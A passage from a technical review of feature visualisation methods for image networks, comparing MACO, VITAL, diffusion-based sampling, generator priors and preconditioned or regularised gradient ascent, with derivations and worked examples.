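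This supports the view, because the parameters that describe images transferred between very different systems, as they should if they are facts about images. The only parameter that did not transfer was the weight given to the prior relative to the network, which we can't estimate from photographs.

### Fixing the magnitude spectrum

Replacing the penalty with a hard constraint removes the need to choose how much weight the penalty gets relative to the activation. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, MACO.

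Fel and colleagues began by using the 2017 Fourier parameterisation to make ten images for each of the 1,000 class outputs of a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. They averaged the Fourier magnitudes of these images and found much more energy at high frequencies than in the average for ImageNet photographs. They did not see this excess in older networks such as LeNet and VGG.

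They suggest that the frequency scaling stops working in very deep models. The scaling slows the growth of fine waves but doesn't stop it, so a gradient that keeps favouring them eventually adds them to the image. The measurement fits this explanation but doesn't show that depth is responsible, because a vision transformer differs from VGG in its whole design as well as its depth.

A penalty would slow the growth of fine waves further, but a large enough gain in activation could still outweigh it. MACO removes the possibility. Any Fourier coefficient can be written as z = re^(iφ), with magnitude r and phase φ. The method works as follows:

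1. Compute the Fourier magnitudes of a large set of natural images, such as ImageNet, and average them at each frequency. The result is a fixed spectrum r, which other studies can reuse.
2. Choose starting phases φ and build the image x = F⁻¹(re^(iφ)), where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform.
3. Take a random crop of the image, enlarge it, add random noise and measure the unit's activation.
4. Update the phases to raise the activation, leave r unchanged, and repeat from the construction of the image.

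The search thus has half as many variables as a search over complete coefficients. Fel and colleagues left the phase free because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. An edge, for instance, appears where the crests and troughs of waves of many frequencies line up.

The constraint also solves the scale problem, because making the activation ten times larger everywhere doesn't change which phases are best. The measured spectrum takes the place of both λ and the frequency scaling factor, so neither has to be set. This is the clearest case so far of a measurement replacing a tuned value.

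The constraint does not ensure that the images "lie in the space of natural images", although the paper says they do. An image made from the average spectrum and random phases meets the constraint perfectly but looks like cloudy noise. The Gaussian prior has the same limitation, since its penalty depends only on magnitudes. In MACO, as in the older methods, whatever makes the picture look like an object has to come from the network or the remaining settings.

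Those settings are still hand-picked:

| Setting | Value in MACO |
|---|---|
| Crop size | Random, averaging 25% of the image, with a standard deviation of 0.1 |
| Noise | Uniform, between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Optimiser | NAdam, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 1.0 |
| Steps | 256 |

Fel and colleagues use two transformations, cropping and adding noise, in place of the ten they used with the Fourier parameterisation. In the paper's tests on a transformer called FlexiViT, removing the crop raised the class score from 5.05 to 8.18, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7, so the two together more than halve the activation that the search can reach. Fel and colleagues keep them because the images are less natural without them, which is a judgement about results that they made with scores as well as by eye.

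The crop size also weakens the link with measured photographs. MACO fixes the spectrum of the whole image, but the network receives an enlarged piece of it. If the piece is half as wide as the image, a wave with 32 cycles across the image has 16 across the network's input. The spectrum of the piece also depends on the crop and on how the phases distribute detail across the image, so MACO does not fix it.

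### When the constraint is too tight

A fixed spectrum suits units that respond to images with an ordinary mixture of coarse and fine detail. Consider two linear units whose patterns have the same phases. One responds ten times more strongly to waves with 32 cycles than to waves with one cycle, and the other has the opposite preference. Under the Gaussian prior, the first unit's picture has a hundred times more fine detail, relative to coarse, than the second's. MACO gives both units the same picture, because it aligns the phases with the unit's pattern and takes every magnitude from the average photograph. Real units are not linear, and phases can still gather fine waves into one part of the image, so less of the difference is lost in practice. Still, a visualisation ought to show which frequencies a unit prefers.

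Fel and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. A network may rely on spurious features, meaning patterns that happen to predict the right answer in the training data. An informative picture of such a feature may need an unnatural spectrum, and a constraint that always produces a natural one would then hide the feature.

*Feature Accentuation* compared three parameterisations on InceptionV1: pixels, Fourier coefficients and MACO. Because the method starts from a photograph, the researchers fixed MACO's magnitudes to those of that photograph instead of the ImageNet average. Pixels led to adversarial noise. Fourier coefficients and MACO both produced meaningful changes, but MACO's pictures were slightly noisier and had lower contrast. The researchers judged MACO "over-constrained" in this context and used Fourier coefficients for the rest of their work.

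A plausible explanation for this result is that each Fourier coefficient describes a wave that crosses the entire picture. Drawing a turtle's shell onto an iguana changes many magnitudes, so a search that must keep them all fixed has to make compensating changes elsewhere, which could appear as noise. The evidence is modest, since the comparison was made by eye, on a single network from the older generation, and for a task that MACO was not designed for. The researchers suggest that MACO may suit deeper models better.

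*Feature Accentuation* also changes the settings that MACO's designers had picked by hand. It keeps the random crops but draws them evenly from the whole image, where MACO favours the centre, and averages 16 of them at each step. Crop size ranged from 5% to 99% in most of its experiments, but the researchers raised the minimum to 60% for individual neurons. They found the added noise unnecessary. Neither the crop settings nor the need for noise carried over from one study to the next, as one would expect of tuned settings.

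### Matching statistics inside the network

The power spectrum does not describe the objects in an image. A richer prior needs more detailed statistics, and the network under study already computes thousands of them. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) use these in place of the spectrum. They found that MACO and the Fourier method still produced repetitive patterns on modern networks. Their method looks for an image whose internal activations are distributed like those of real images that excite the unit, instead of maximising the unit's activation.

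The program first chooses the reference images. For a class output, it picks random photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, it cuts training photographs into patches, scores each patch by the unit's average activation, and keeps the highest-scoring patches from different photographs.

The program then compares activations channel by channel. Suppose a channel has the values 3, 0, 7 and 1 at four positions in the synthetic image, and 0, 4, 2 and 0 in a reference image. Sorting both lists from largest to smallest pairs 7 with 4, 3 with 2, 1 with 0 and 0 with 0. The average squared difference is (9 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.75. Each value in the synthetic image now has a target, so backpropagation can compute how to change the pixels. With several reference images, the program averages their sorted lists before pairing the values.

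This comparison ignores where the values occur and checks only how many there are of each size. It therefore directly discourages the repeated fragments that Nguyen and colleagues had tried to prevent with their five-phase schedule, because several ostrich heads would produce several strong responses in a channel that detects heads, while most photographs of an ostrich produce one. Görgün and colleagues compare the sorted values directly because they found that activations do not consistently follow a Gaussian or other standard distribution. This makes their prior more realistic than the one behind the 1/k² derivation, but it no longer reduces to a formula.

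VITAL makes a further correction for hidden units. A unit that detects beaks may have reference patches full of grass because birds often stand on it, and matching the activations would then put grass into the picture. To prevent this, VITAL multiplies each activation by a relevance score before the comparison. The score comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a unit's activation back through the network and estimates how much each earlier activation contributed. This removes the grass if the estimate is right, so the picture depends on the accuracy of a second interpretability method.

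VITAL has no trade-off between an activation and a prior, but it still has settings to choose. Görgün and colleagues used a small ablation study (trials with parts of the method removed) to decide which layers to match. On ResNet50, matching the outputs of the first and last blocks was enough for high-quality images. In the main experiments they matched five layers for class outputs and four for hidden units. The prior is built from the network's own features, but older pixel penalties were still useful. They added one on total variation and one on the size of the pixel values, each with its own weight, because these reduced noise and small artefacts.

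The paper defines the loss as a sum of squared differences across layers. A layer whose activations are ten times larger than another's therefore counts a hundred times as much, unless the program corrects for scale.

A more basic concern is that VITAL imports statistics from reference images that the researcher has already selected for the class or the unit, so some of what appears in the picture will come from that selection. Mahendran and Vedaldi considered a similar approach in 2015, when they discussed style transfer, which copies the texture of one picture onto another by matching statistics from several layers. They accepted that it gave more pleasing images and made a separate prior unnecessary, but they preferred a generic prior for studying deep features because the imported statistics would bias the reconstruction. A penalty derived from the 1/k² law is far cruder, but it contains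 no information about birds, so any bird in the picture must have come from the network.

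## The view that one best image should give way to a distribution

Total variation, MACO and VITAL rely on different statistics of photographs, but each run produces a single image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* rejects the single image and explains a unit by a probability distribution over images. The user looks at samples from that distribution.

One of its examples uses images generated for a feature of DINOv3, a recent vision network, at rising levels of activation. At low levels the images mostly showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings, often without a ball. At high levels they always contained a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied, so a search for the maximum would have shown only the ball.

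### The closest distribution with a given average activation

Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and q(x) the distribution offered as an explanation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far q departs from p:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))]

where E_q means the average over images drawn from q. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and grows as q favours images that are rare under p. The researchers choose the q with the smallest divergence among all distributions whose average activation is at least m. The small divergence is meant to keep the images readable, and the target m ties them to the unit. The solution is

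q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z(β)

Here Z(β) is the average of exp(βs(x)) over natural images, which makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 1, each extra unit of activation makes an image about 2.7 times as probable relative to its natural frequency. The proof takes four steps:

1. For any q, inserting the formula for q_β into the definition of the divergence gives KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − βE_q[s] + log Z(β).
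2. A divergence is never negative, so KL(q‖p) ≥ βE_q[s] − log Z(β).
3. If q reaches the target, then E_q[s] ≥ m, and so KL(q‖p) ≥ βm − log Z(β).
4. Choose β so that the average activation of q_β is exactly m. Then q_β meets this lower bound, and no other distribution does, because KL(q‖q_β) is zero only when q = q_β.

The average activation under q_β rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the activation, so a one-dimensional search finds the β at which the average reaches m. If natural images already reach m on average, β is zero and the explanation is p itself.

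The exponential form therefore follows from the aim. The distribution's peak is the image that a regularised search would find with the penalty −log p(x) and λ = 1/β. The derivation supports an objective that researchers already use, but implies that they should sample from the distribution instead of searching for its peak.

### Thresholds and averages

We could instead require every image to exceed a threshold. The closest distribution to p is then p restricted to the images above the threshold, and its divergence from p is minus the logarithm of the fraction of natural images above it. Picking the dataset examples with the highest activation is a version of this.

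For example, suppose each coordinate of a natural image is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and the unit's activation s(x) = w·x is the image's component along a direction w of length 1. The activation is then also standard normal. It exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, which gives a divergence of −ln 0.00135 = 6.61. Images above this threshold have an average activation of 3.28.

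For the exponential solution, multiply the bell curve of the activation by exp(βs) and complete the square:

exp(−s²/2) × exp(βs) = exp(β²/2) × exp(−(s − β)²/2)

The curve stays the same width, and its centre moves to β. The average activation is therefore β, log Z(β) is β²/2, and the divergence is β² − β²/2 = β²/2. The exponential solution reaches the same average of 3.28 at β = 3.28, with a divergence of only 5.39.

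| | Threshold at 3 | Exponential, β = 3.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| Divergence from natural images | 6.61 | 5.39 |
| Images with activation below 3 | 0% | 39% |
| Images with activation from 3 to 3.5 | 83% | 20% |
| Probability that moves when the average rises by 0.09 | 28% | 4% |

The last two rows illustrate the researchers' main complaints about thresholds. Most of the selected images barely exceed the threshold, and raising it from 3 to 3.1 removes 28% of them, so a unit's apparent meaning can depend on the exact cut-off.

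The exponential solution q_β has the smaller divergence for any unit, because it is by definition the closest to p of all the candidates with the same average activation, and the threshold distribution is one of these. But this comparison uses average activation as the measure of success, and that choice needs a separate argument. A researcher who wants every picture to excite the unit strongly would object that 39% of the samples from q_β fall below 3.

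### Why the most probable image is untypical

Colour images of 224 × 224 pixels have 150,528 dimensions. In the same Gaussian model with β = 10, q_β for these images is a Gaussian centred on 10w, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Its most probable image is 10w, whose norm is 10. A sample is 10w plus independent noise in each coordinate, so its squared norm averages 150,528 + 100. Its norm is therefore typically about 388, and almost all samples have norms between 386 and 390.

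The density is highest at the centre, but the region around the centre has so little volume that samples almost never fall there. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an upper bound of exp(−9d/64) on the chance that a sample from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions has less than half the usual norm. For images of this size, that is less than 1 in 10^9,000. Adding a little noise to the optimum doesn't solve the problem, because the noise would need a norm of about 388.

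So even with the correct prior, activation maximisation finds an image with about a fortieth of the usual contrast and none of a real image's incidental detail. This is a sound argument against the claim that the optimum looks like a natural image that excites the unit.

This view is weaker as a criticism of using the optimum to explain what a unit detects. In this example, the optimum is a faint copy of w, the pattern that the unit detects. A typical sample has about the same activation, but the pattern makes up only 0.07% of its squared norm and is invisible. A viewer would have to average about 1,500 samples before the remaining noise was as weak as the pattern. Samples are more useful when a unit responds to several kinds of image, as the tennis feature does, because a single optimum shows only one kind and an average blurs them together.

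Another advantage of sampling over searching for the peak is that, in principle, the parameterisation doesn't affect the result. A nonlinear change of variables can move the peak of a density to a different image, but it doesn't change the distribution over images.

### Generator networks and Plug and Play

Drawing samples requires a model that can produce natural images, which a penalty such as total variation can't do. Two methods from 2016 introduced learned models for this purpose. The first, described by Nguyen and colleagues, used a generator, a network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. The codes are the activations of a late layer of CaffeNet, and the generator learned to reconstruct the photograph that produced each code. Another network learned to distinguish the generator's images from photographs, and the generator learned to make images that this network would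 classify as photographs.

To visualise a unit, the program adjusts the code h to increase s(G(h)), where G(h) is the generated image. It applies a small squared penalty to the code and clips its values. Each step in the code changes the whole image coherently, so the results had more natural colours and more complete objects than those of earlier methods. However, searches from different starting points often ended in nearly the same picture. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the result was usually a close-up against a green background.

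Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this lack of variety by turning the search into a sampler. For an image x and a class c, their update is

x ← x + ε₁∇log p(x) + ε₂∇log p(c | x) + noise with standard deviation ε₃

The first term moves the image towards a more plausible image of any kind, the second moves it towards the class, and the noise helps the search explore. The rule adapts Langevin sampling, a standard method. If ε₁ and ε₂ are equal and small, and ε₃² is twice their value, a long run visits images approximately as often as they occur in p(x | c). The theory leaves one small step size to choose. Among older methods, the bare search corresponds to the weights (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) = (0, 1, 0), and the squared-pixel penalty to (λ, 1, 0).

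Simonyan and colleagues got less striking images from the class probability than from the raw score. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a numerical problem may have caused this, rather than the inclusion of the other classes. The gradient of a probability contains the probability itself as a factor, so it nearly vanishes when the starting image has a probability of one in a thousand. Taking the logarithm removes this factor. Nguyen and colleagues recommend the log-probability because the sampling rule requires it and because it worked well in their experiments.

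The prior term needs the gradient of log p, which they estimated with a denoising autoencoder. This is a network R that learns to remove Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. For small σ,

∇log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ²

because the denoiser moves an image towards more probable ones. A denoiser for pixels modelled images poorly and explored slowly, so the researchers applied the rule to the generator's codes instead.

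They replaced the weights that the theory prescribes with separate weights, which they found worked better. One version used ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻⁵, and absorbed σ² into ε₁. They had trained its denoiser with σ = 1, so the prior had a hundred-thousandth of the weight that Bayes' rule assigns to it. With a step of 1, the theory would also require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The version that produced the best images reduced the noise to 10⁻¹⁷. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds away a number this small when adding it to a value near 1, so this version had practically no noise.

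The researchers give two reasons for separating the weights. Their sampler skips a correction step that would reject some moves, and the randomness of stochastic gradients breaks the link between step size and noise. The second reason applies better to training, where each step uses a different batch of data, than to a search through fixed networks. In their trials, a large ε₁ made the samples generic, and more noise often made the images worse without reliably speeding up exploration. The researchers took the rule's three terms from the theory but set the weights by looking at samples.

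The samples were nonetheless more varied. For a hidden neuron that earlier work had labelled a face detector, the method produced a range of images that a single optimum could not have shown: human faces, dog faces and objects that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house.

### Guiding a diffusion model

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the generator with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. Starting from pure noise, an unguided run ends with a new image that resembles the training photographs. The researchers' method, EnergyDPS, adds guidance from the unit:

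1. Start from random noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to predict the clean image x̂₀ that lies behind the current noisy image.
3. Combine the current image, the prediction and some fresh noise to form a slightly less noisy image, as in an unguided run.
4. Measure the unit's activation on x̂₀ and work out how a change in the noisy image would affect it.
5. Move the less noisy image by ζβ∇s(x̂₀), where ζ is a step size, and repeat from step 2.

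The method needs no further training for each new unit. In the researchers' tests, generating an image took 96 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, about twice as long as with MACO.

The main text states that EnergyDPS provably samples from q_β under mild conditions, but the theorem in the appendix concerns an ideal version. If X₀ is the unknown clean image behind a noisy image x_t, exact sampling requires the correction

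∇log E[exp(βs(X₀)) | x_t]

which averages over all the clean images that could lie behind the noise. EnergyDPS substitutes β∇s(x̂₀), so it measures the unit once, on the average of those images. For a linear unit in the Gaussian model the two corrections are equal. For real units they can differ greatly, particularly early in the run, when x̂₀ is a blur. Suppose half of the possible clean images contain a tennis ball and half do not. The blurred average may contain nothing that a ball detector recognises, although half of the images behind it would excite the detector strongly.

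The researchers acknowledge this approximation in the appendix. They explain that an existing alternative learns the exact correction, but would need separate training for every unit and every β. Their compromise is understandable with thousands of features to visualise, but it means the proof does not cover the images they show.

They also tested the method on a two-dimensional distribution with four clusters, where the necessary gradients have exact formulas. At equal average scores, EnergyDPS stayed closer to the original distribution than either selecting the highest-scoring points or optimising with a regulariser. However, the regulariser rewarded points higher on the vertical axis, which had no connection with the four clusters, so the second comparison doesn't show how a well-chosen regulariser would perform.

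### Steering by text

Other recent methods guide a diffusion model through its text input. DiffExplainer adjusts a few artificial words in the prompt until the resulting images excite the unit, and DEXTER searches for real words. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the prompt is an information bottleneck, because the search can reach only distributions that some prompt produces.

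The argument reuses the first step of the derivation. For any q that reaches the target m, with β chosen so that q_β has average activation m,

KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β)

If no prompt produces q_β, the last term is positive even for the best prompt, which therefore does worse than q_β. The same is true of any restricted set of distributions that excludes q_β, and the inequality does not show how much worse the best prompt does. A short prompt may come very close to q_β for a unit that detects candles, but a particular mesh texture may be hard to describe in words.

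The experiments give the argument some support. On one DINOv3 feature, DEXTER's best image reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer reached 16.5 on the same feature, slightly above EnergyDPS's 15.8, so a prompt did not prevent high activation. The researchers report that DiffExplainer's pictures often drifted towards subjects unlike those in the dataset examples. But DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and EnergyDPS used an unconditional model trained on ImageNet, so the difference in subjects could come from the underlying model as well as the prompt.

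### Settings that remain

The derivation fixes the form of q_β, but a working program needs several more choices.

| Setting | Choice for DINOv3 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Target activation | Close to that of the top four dataset examples | Makes the methods comparable |
| Guidance rate | 0.1 | None |
| Activation of a feature over the image | 30% of its maximum plus 70% of its average positive value | More stable, with fewer repeated textures |
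| Cap | Guidance stops above a chosen activation | Prevents extreme activations from dominating |
| Noise schedule and step sizes | Taken from an earlier diffusion method | None beyond following that method |
| Diffusion model | Trained on ImageNet | Approximates natural images |

The target is the most important of these, because it determines β. Tying it to dataset examples makes it measurable but also very high, since the average sample must excite the unit about as much as the most extreme photographs in a large dataset. For one feature, unguided samples had an average activation of 0.001, and the strongest guidance raised this to 16. The researchers show that reweighting a finite dataset puts almost all the weight on its top images as β grows. At such a high target, any variety beyond those few photographs comes from how the diffusion model generalises.

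The cap changes the distribution. Under q_β, higher activation always raises an image's probability relative to its natural frequency. If the guidance stops at a cap, activation beyond it does not raise the probability further, and the program is closer to sampling from p(x) exp(β min(s(x), cap)). That may be a sensible target, but the researchers derived a different one. The 30% mixture also changes which quantity counts as the unit's activation, and they chose it partly because it reduced repetitive textures.

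This is still an improvement on the 2017 recipe, because a user can state what m means and check whether the samples reach it, which isn't possible for a jitter of 16 pixels. The remaining numbers are ordinary tuned settings.

### Content that comes from the generator

A strong image model can add things that the unit does not respond to, partly because of the formula for q_β. If two images have the same activation, the factor exp(βs(x)) is the same for both, so their relative probability is the same under q_β as under the prior p. Even a perfect sampler would therefore show whole birds for a unit that detects beaks, a weakness that dataset examples share.

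In one experiment, the researchers guided EnergyDPS with both a feature and a score from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, in this case a description of a great white shark. Across four images, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the CLIP score rose from 4 to 41, and the subject of the images changed markedly. The researchers conclude that outside objectives can take over a visualisation. But adding a term ηf(x) inside the exponential is mathematically the same as replacing the prior p(x) with p(x) exp(ηf(x)), so the experiment is also evidence that a different prior can change the picture while the activation stays almost the same.

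Nguyen and colleagues raise this concern about generators in their survey, but they also give evidence that a generator can be flexible. They trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, and the generator's pictures for it had swapped colours too. They also searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting pictures showed branches without birds, so the generator had not added the expected object. When the researchers erased the bird from a real photograph, the network still described one, as the generated pictures had suggested it would. Both effects are large and easy to see, so these cases don't rule out that a generator adds plausible details that nobody thinks to check.

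Comparing the image before and after the search can help to show where its content came from. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* starts each search from an image that the diffusion model generates while the program artificially amplifies the chosen feature. For a feature that seems to detect human figures, these starting images were mostly plain grey-blue. The search produced clear figures at two of the three stages of the diffusion process examined, so those figures were not simply left over from the start. At the third stage, the result was plain and resembled the starting image. This comparison tests only the influence of the starting image. The researchers also tuned the strength of the amplification and the regularisers by eye, and keeping the values that gave clearer images could itself favour recognisable subjects.

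A more direct test would be to visualise the same units with different image models and compare the content. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* includes part of such a test, using a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. One automatic measure of image quality fell clearly and another barely changed. Neither measure shows whether faces appeared in pictures of units unrelated to faces, as they would if the objection were right.

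The researchers reply that users should interpret the images relative to the chosen prior, and they accept that a narrow prior can distort the images. They defend natural images as the reference on the grounds that people can inspect them and the network was trained on them. In fields where people can't read the raw data, the researchers suggest placing the prior on a more readable representation. They also acknowledge that a natural-image prior can favour plausible pictures and miss "non-natural but model-relevant evidence". If a unit responds strongly to a texture that never occurs in photographs, p gives that texture almost no probability, and the samples are likely to leave it out however accurately the program draws them.

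## The view that the settings only steer the search

A perfect sampler gives the same distribution in any parameterisation, but a search for a single image can end at different pictures depending on the parameterisation. *Feature Visualization* offers a largely reassuring explanation. Writing the image in Fourier coefficients, or blurring the gradient, does not change the objective or rule out any image, so it may simply make the same search easier. The abstract puts this strongly, stating that visualisations are often "limited by optimization problems that can be solved with standard techniques".

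If such settings only steer the search, they need no justification beyond speed. However, the theory came after Mordvintsev had found by experiment that evening out the frequencies in the gradient radically changed the images. Olah then reinterpreted the trick as gradient ascent in different variables.

### The same peaks by another route

When the program writes the image as x = Az and optimises z, each step changes the image by ηAAᵀ∇s(x) instead of η∇s(x). If the matrix A is invertible, AAᵀ∇s(x) is zero exactly where ∇s(x) is zero, so both searches have the same stationary points, the images at which they can stop.

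A function of two variables shows what the change of route can gain:

s(x₁, x₂) = −½(x₁² + 100x₂²)

The quadratic objective peaks at (0, 0), with curvature 1 in the first direction and 100 in the second. Each step of plain gradient ascent with step size η multiplies x₁ by 1 − η and x₂ by 1 − 100η. If η is above 0.02, x₂ overshoots further each time, so the steep direction limits the speed in the shallow one. At η = 0.01, x₂ reaches the peak in one step, while x₁ needs 459 steps to cover 99% of the distance.

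Substituting x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₂/10 turns the function into −½(z₁² + z₂²). The peak is still at the origin, and a single step with η = 1 now reaches it from any starting point.

The best preconditioner for this function undoes its curvature, but the 2017 recipe takes its frequency scaling from photographs. That scaling would undo the curvature if the objective consisted mainly of the smoothness penalty derived from the 1/k² model, because the penalty's curvature grows as k² and dividing each coefficient by k cancels the growth. The recipe has no such penalty. The curvature of its objective comes from the network, and the spectrum of photographs is at most indirect evidence of it. The scaling is therefore a reasonable guess at how to speed up the search, but it can't be derived from photographs alone.

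### Which peak the search reaches

An activation usually has many peaks, and each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the search ends there. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* illustrates how a change of variables can reshape the basins. Two variables, x and y, each try to minimise

L(z) = (z² − 1)²

which has minima at 1 and −1. With separate searches, each variable goes to the minimum on its own side of zero. From x = 0.1 and y = −0.3, they end at 1 and −1. Now write x = a + c and y = b + c, so that the two share the variable c. The steeper slope at y pulls c downwards, x crosses zero, and with small steps both end at −1. The objective has not changed, and both end points were available all along.

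The article uses this effect deliberately to keep features such as eyes in the same place across a series of related visualisations. The effect can also change what a reader learns about a unit. If one basin leads to a dog's head and another to fur, the parameterisation influences which one the reader sees, and the shared stationary points give no reason to prefer either image.

Some parameterisations go further and rule out some images entirely. The same article describes a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, with the search adjusting the network's weights. Neighbouring pixels must then have somewhat similar colours, and deeper networks produce finer detail. Because the architecture constrains the picture, the argument from invertible matrices does not cover this case.

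### Stopping early as a prior

The argument about stationary points also assumes that the search arrives at one. A linear unit has none. Let its activation be Σ g_k x_k, where x_k is the image's coefficient for the wave with k cycles and g_k is the constant gradient for that wave. Start from a grey image, with every coefficient at zero, and scale each wave by 1/k, so that x_k = z_k/k. Each step of plain ascent adds ηg_k/k to z_k. After T steps the image is

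x_k = ηT · g_k / k²

Compare this with a search in which the frequency scaling is absent and the objective includes a smoothness penalty of strength λ:

Σ g_k x_k − (λ/2) Σ k²x_k²

Setting the derivative to zero gives x_k = g_k/(λk²). The two images are identical if

λ = 1/(ηT)

So a scaled search that stops after T steps gives exactly the same picture as the Gaussian model of photographs, even though the program includes no penalty. Doubling the number of steps halves the strength of the implicit prior. Without the frequency scaling, the same calculation gives x_k = ηTg_k, which corresponds to the squared-pixel penalty.

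The stopped and penalised searches match only approximately when the activation curves towards a peak. In a direction where the stopped search has covered 63% of the distance to the peak, the penalised search covers 50%. Still, as long as the search stops well short of a peak, the preconditioner determines how the image differs from that peak, in the same way that an assumption about images would.

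This justifies the frequency scaling better than speed does. It also means that the step count needs its own justification, because running the search for longer in the hope of a more accurate answer also weakens the prior.

### What Adam changes

The calculation above used plain gradient steps, whereas the 2017 recipe uses Adam. Because Adam rescales every gradient by its typical size, a constant gradient moves each variable by about η per step, however strong it is. With frequency scaling, the magnitudes after T steps are

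|x_k| ≈ ηT / k

The strength of the gradient no longer affects the result. The table compares a 64-cycle wave with a one-cycle wave in the resulting image, for three linear units.

| Search | Gradient ten times stronger for the fine wave | Equal gradients | Gradient ten times stronger for the coarse wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps, no frequency scaling | 1,000% | 100% | 10% |
| Plain steps, scaling by 1/k | 0.24% | 0.024% | 0.0024% |
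| Adam, scaling by 1/k | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

*Magnitude of the fine wave as a percentage of the coarse one*

In the last row, the picture has the spectrum of an average photograph regardless of what the unit responds to, much as it does by design in MACO. A program that stores each Fourier coefficient as a real and an imaginary part also distorts the phases. It changes both parts by the same amount, which pushes the phase towards one of four diagonal directions, up to 45 degrees from the correct one.

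A real network's gradient changes during the run, which weakens the effect. If a variable's gradient alternates between 3 and −1, its mean is 1 and its root mean square is √5, so Adam moves it at about 0.45 of full speed. Variables with steady gradients travel furthest. This may help explain the excess of fine detail that Fel and colleagues found in their images of a vision transformer. The calculation for a constant gradient predicts no such excess, but it could arise if the network's gradient is steadier for fine waves than for coarse ones. Nobody has measured whether it is, at least in the work discussed here.

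Adam has a different effect when the variables are pixels. If the size of a step is measured by the largest change to any single pixel, the direction of steepest ascent changes every pixel by the same amount. *Feature Visualization* compares the directions of steepest ascent under several measures of step size and finds that this direction increases high frequencies, while the one for decorrelated variables reduces them. The same optimiser can therefore favour noise in one parameterisation and a natural spectrum in another, so a justification for "Adam at 0.05" has to cover the variables as well as the learning rate.

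### Speed or regularisation

Olah and his co-authors found it "hard to tell for sure" whether the preconditioner merely speeds up the search or also regularises it. Plain ascent was still improving in their longest runs, so it might have reached the same result with more steps. But with every other regulariser switched off, the preconditioner still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. They also found it difficult to compare the methods fairly, because each has its own best step size.

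The two answers are compatible. In the linear case, a preconditioned search that stops early is a regularised search, and the first observation shows that the searches did stop early. It remains open whether the two parameterisations would lead to the same result if the searches ran to convergence. Testing this would require runs from several starting points in both parameterisations, each long enough for the gradient to vanish.

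Speed is a poor basis for choosing a setting. A user could pick the preconditioner that reaches the highest activation in 500 steps without inspecting a single image, and the setting would then be derived in the strict sense. But the bare search already reaches high activations with static, so this method could easily select settings that produce static sooner.

### Blurring the image or the update

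Baust and colleagues place many of these techniques in one scheme, which they borrowed from the alignment of medical images. Each step applies two filters:

x ← K₁(x + ηK₂∇s(x))

K₂ smooths the update before the program adds it to the image, and K₁ smooths the whole image afterwards. Using only K₂ gives gradient blurring, and using only K₁ gives image blurring.

Image blurring hides a penalty on the squared brightness gradient, and the strength of this penalty follows from a short calculation. Let ω be 2π divided by the wavelength in pixels. A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies a wave by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which is about 1 − σ²ω²/2 if the blur is small. A gradient step on the penalty λ∫|∇x|² multiplies the same wave by 1 − 2ηλω². The two agree if

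λ = σ²/(4η)

The hidden penalty is inversely proportional to the step size η, so halving η doubles the penalty. A user who lowers η to search more carefully but keeps the same blur will get a smoother picture and may take it for a more accurate one.

For a wider blur, the equivalence fails at fine scales. Where the search converges, the blur acts like a penalty that grows with exp(σ²ω²/2) − 1 instead of σ²ω²/2. With a blur one pixel wide, the penalty on the finest possible stripes is about 28 times what the squared-gradient formula gives, which is one reason Gaussian blurring seems to remove so much fine detail.

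Baust and colleagues also make an error in estimating how blurs accumulate. They treat two blurs of width σ as one of width 2σ, but the squares of the widths add, not the widths themselves. After 160 steps the first update therefore has a blur of about 12.6σ, not 160σ. The contrast they draw with gradient blurring still holds.

### The Sobolev gradient

Their own proposal replaces the Gaussian filter with one derived from a different definition of distance. The gradient is the direction that raises the activation most for a step of a given length, and the usual length counts only how much each pixel changes. A Sobolev length also counts how much the change varies from one pixel to the next, with a weight γ, so a noisy step is longer than a smooth one. The steepest direction under this definition is

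(Id − γΔ)⁻¹∇s(x)

Here Id leaves an image unchanged, and Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives across and down the image. For a single wave, the formula divides the gradient by 1 + γω².

For fine waves, the Sobolev filter roughly divides the gradient by γω², so it is nearly the same preconditioner as the frequency scaling in the 2017 recipe, though the two were derived differently. Both weaken fine waves less than a Gaussian filter does. If γ = σ²/2, so that the Sobolev and Gaussian filters treat coarse waves alike, a wave with ω = 4/σ keeps 11% of its gradient under the Sobolev filter and 0.03% under the Gaussian.

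The Sobolev filter, when applied to the whole image, matches the squared-gradient penalty exactly, whatever the filter's width. The search stops where ∇s(x) = −(γ/η)Δx, which is the condition for the best image under a penalty of strength γ/(2η).

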